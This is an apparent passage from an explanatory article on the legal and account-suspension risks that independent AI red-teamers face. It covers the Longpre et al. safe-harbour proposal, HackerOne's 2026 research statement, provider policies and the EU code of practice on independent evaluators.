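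Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Many violations of the first can also be crimes. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a researcher who is looking for biased or harmful answers rather than a security flaw. Generating some kinds of material is also illegal in certain places, even for a test.

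Longpre and colleagues would also require good-faith researchers to stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, avoid disrupting the service and report what they find promptly. Researchers would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. According to the paper, when companies give no guidance, some researchers share results with only a few close contacts, so the public and other researchers learn about a problem late or not at all.

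These risks affect which assumptions get tested. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone could download them without risking an account. But a downloaded model lacks whatever the provider adds, and several of the wrong assumptions in the published cases were about those additions. Longpre and colleagues based their observations on informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this research, so they may have understated how many others the risks deterred.

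In the rule, a possible suspension raises the cost of a test. A 10% chance of losing an account worth 50 adds 5 to the original cost of 5, which raises the break-even chance of error from 6.25% to 12.5%. The researcher bears this cost while the service's users get most of the benefit, so researchers will skip some tests that would be worthwhile overall.

### Safe harbours and their standing in 2026

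Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and would treat their work as authorised. The company could not be the only judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had reserved the right to be. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal after a suspension.

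A researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts, so the proposal bases protection on conduct, which somebody can judge afterwards. That works well for lawsuits, but a provider has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are still arriving. Approval in advance would help, though it favours people with connections to an approved institution. Longpre and colleagues recognise that companies might choose only a few partners or leave out their critics.

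Companies also worry about when researchers publish. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing to avoid harming customers and others. The policy also limits researchers to the minimum needed to show that a weakness exists. Both conditions are reasonable for a security hole, which one successful attempt can demonstrate, but they fit less well with measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests, which takes many attempts.

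OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear. Progress elsewhere was slow, and Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard statement for AI research. Companies that choose to adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to relax some of their terms of service and to support researchers if a third party sues them. According to HackerOne (2026), the statement covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but this doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the statement. CyberScoop reported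 at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of such research. OpenAI, for instance, selects its own outside testers and decides what to commission from them.

Some rules have since loosened, though the changes help people who use Claude to examine other systems more than people who test Claude's own safeguards. A mid-2026 version of Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such policies, reports that a revision effective from 12 November added a verification programme for cybersecurity research that could serve both attack and defence.

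Google made a narrower change after a developer lost access to an entire Google account. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that the company now promises users who break the terms of its coding tool, Antigravity, will lose access only to that tool. This gives researchers no special permission, but a test that breaks those terms should no longer put their email at risk.

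Europe has concentrated on evaluators who work with the developer. The EU's code of practice for AI, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. It exempts models already shown to be comparably safe and companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than an outsider with an ordinary account can see, but such access does not protect a researcher who tests the public service uninvited.
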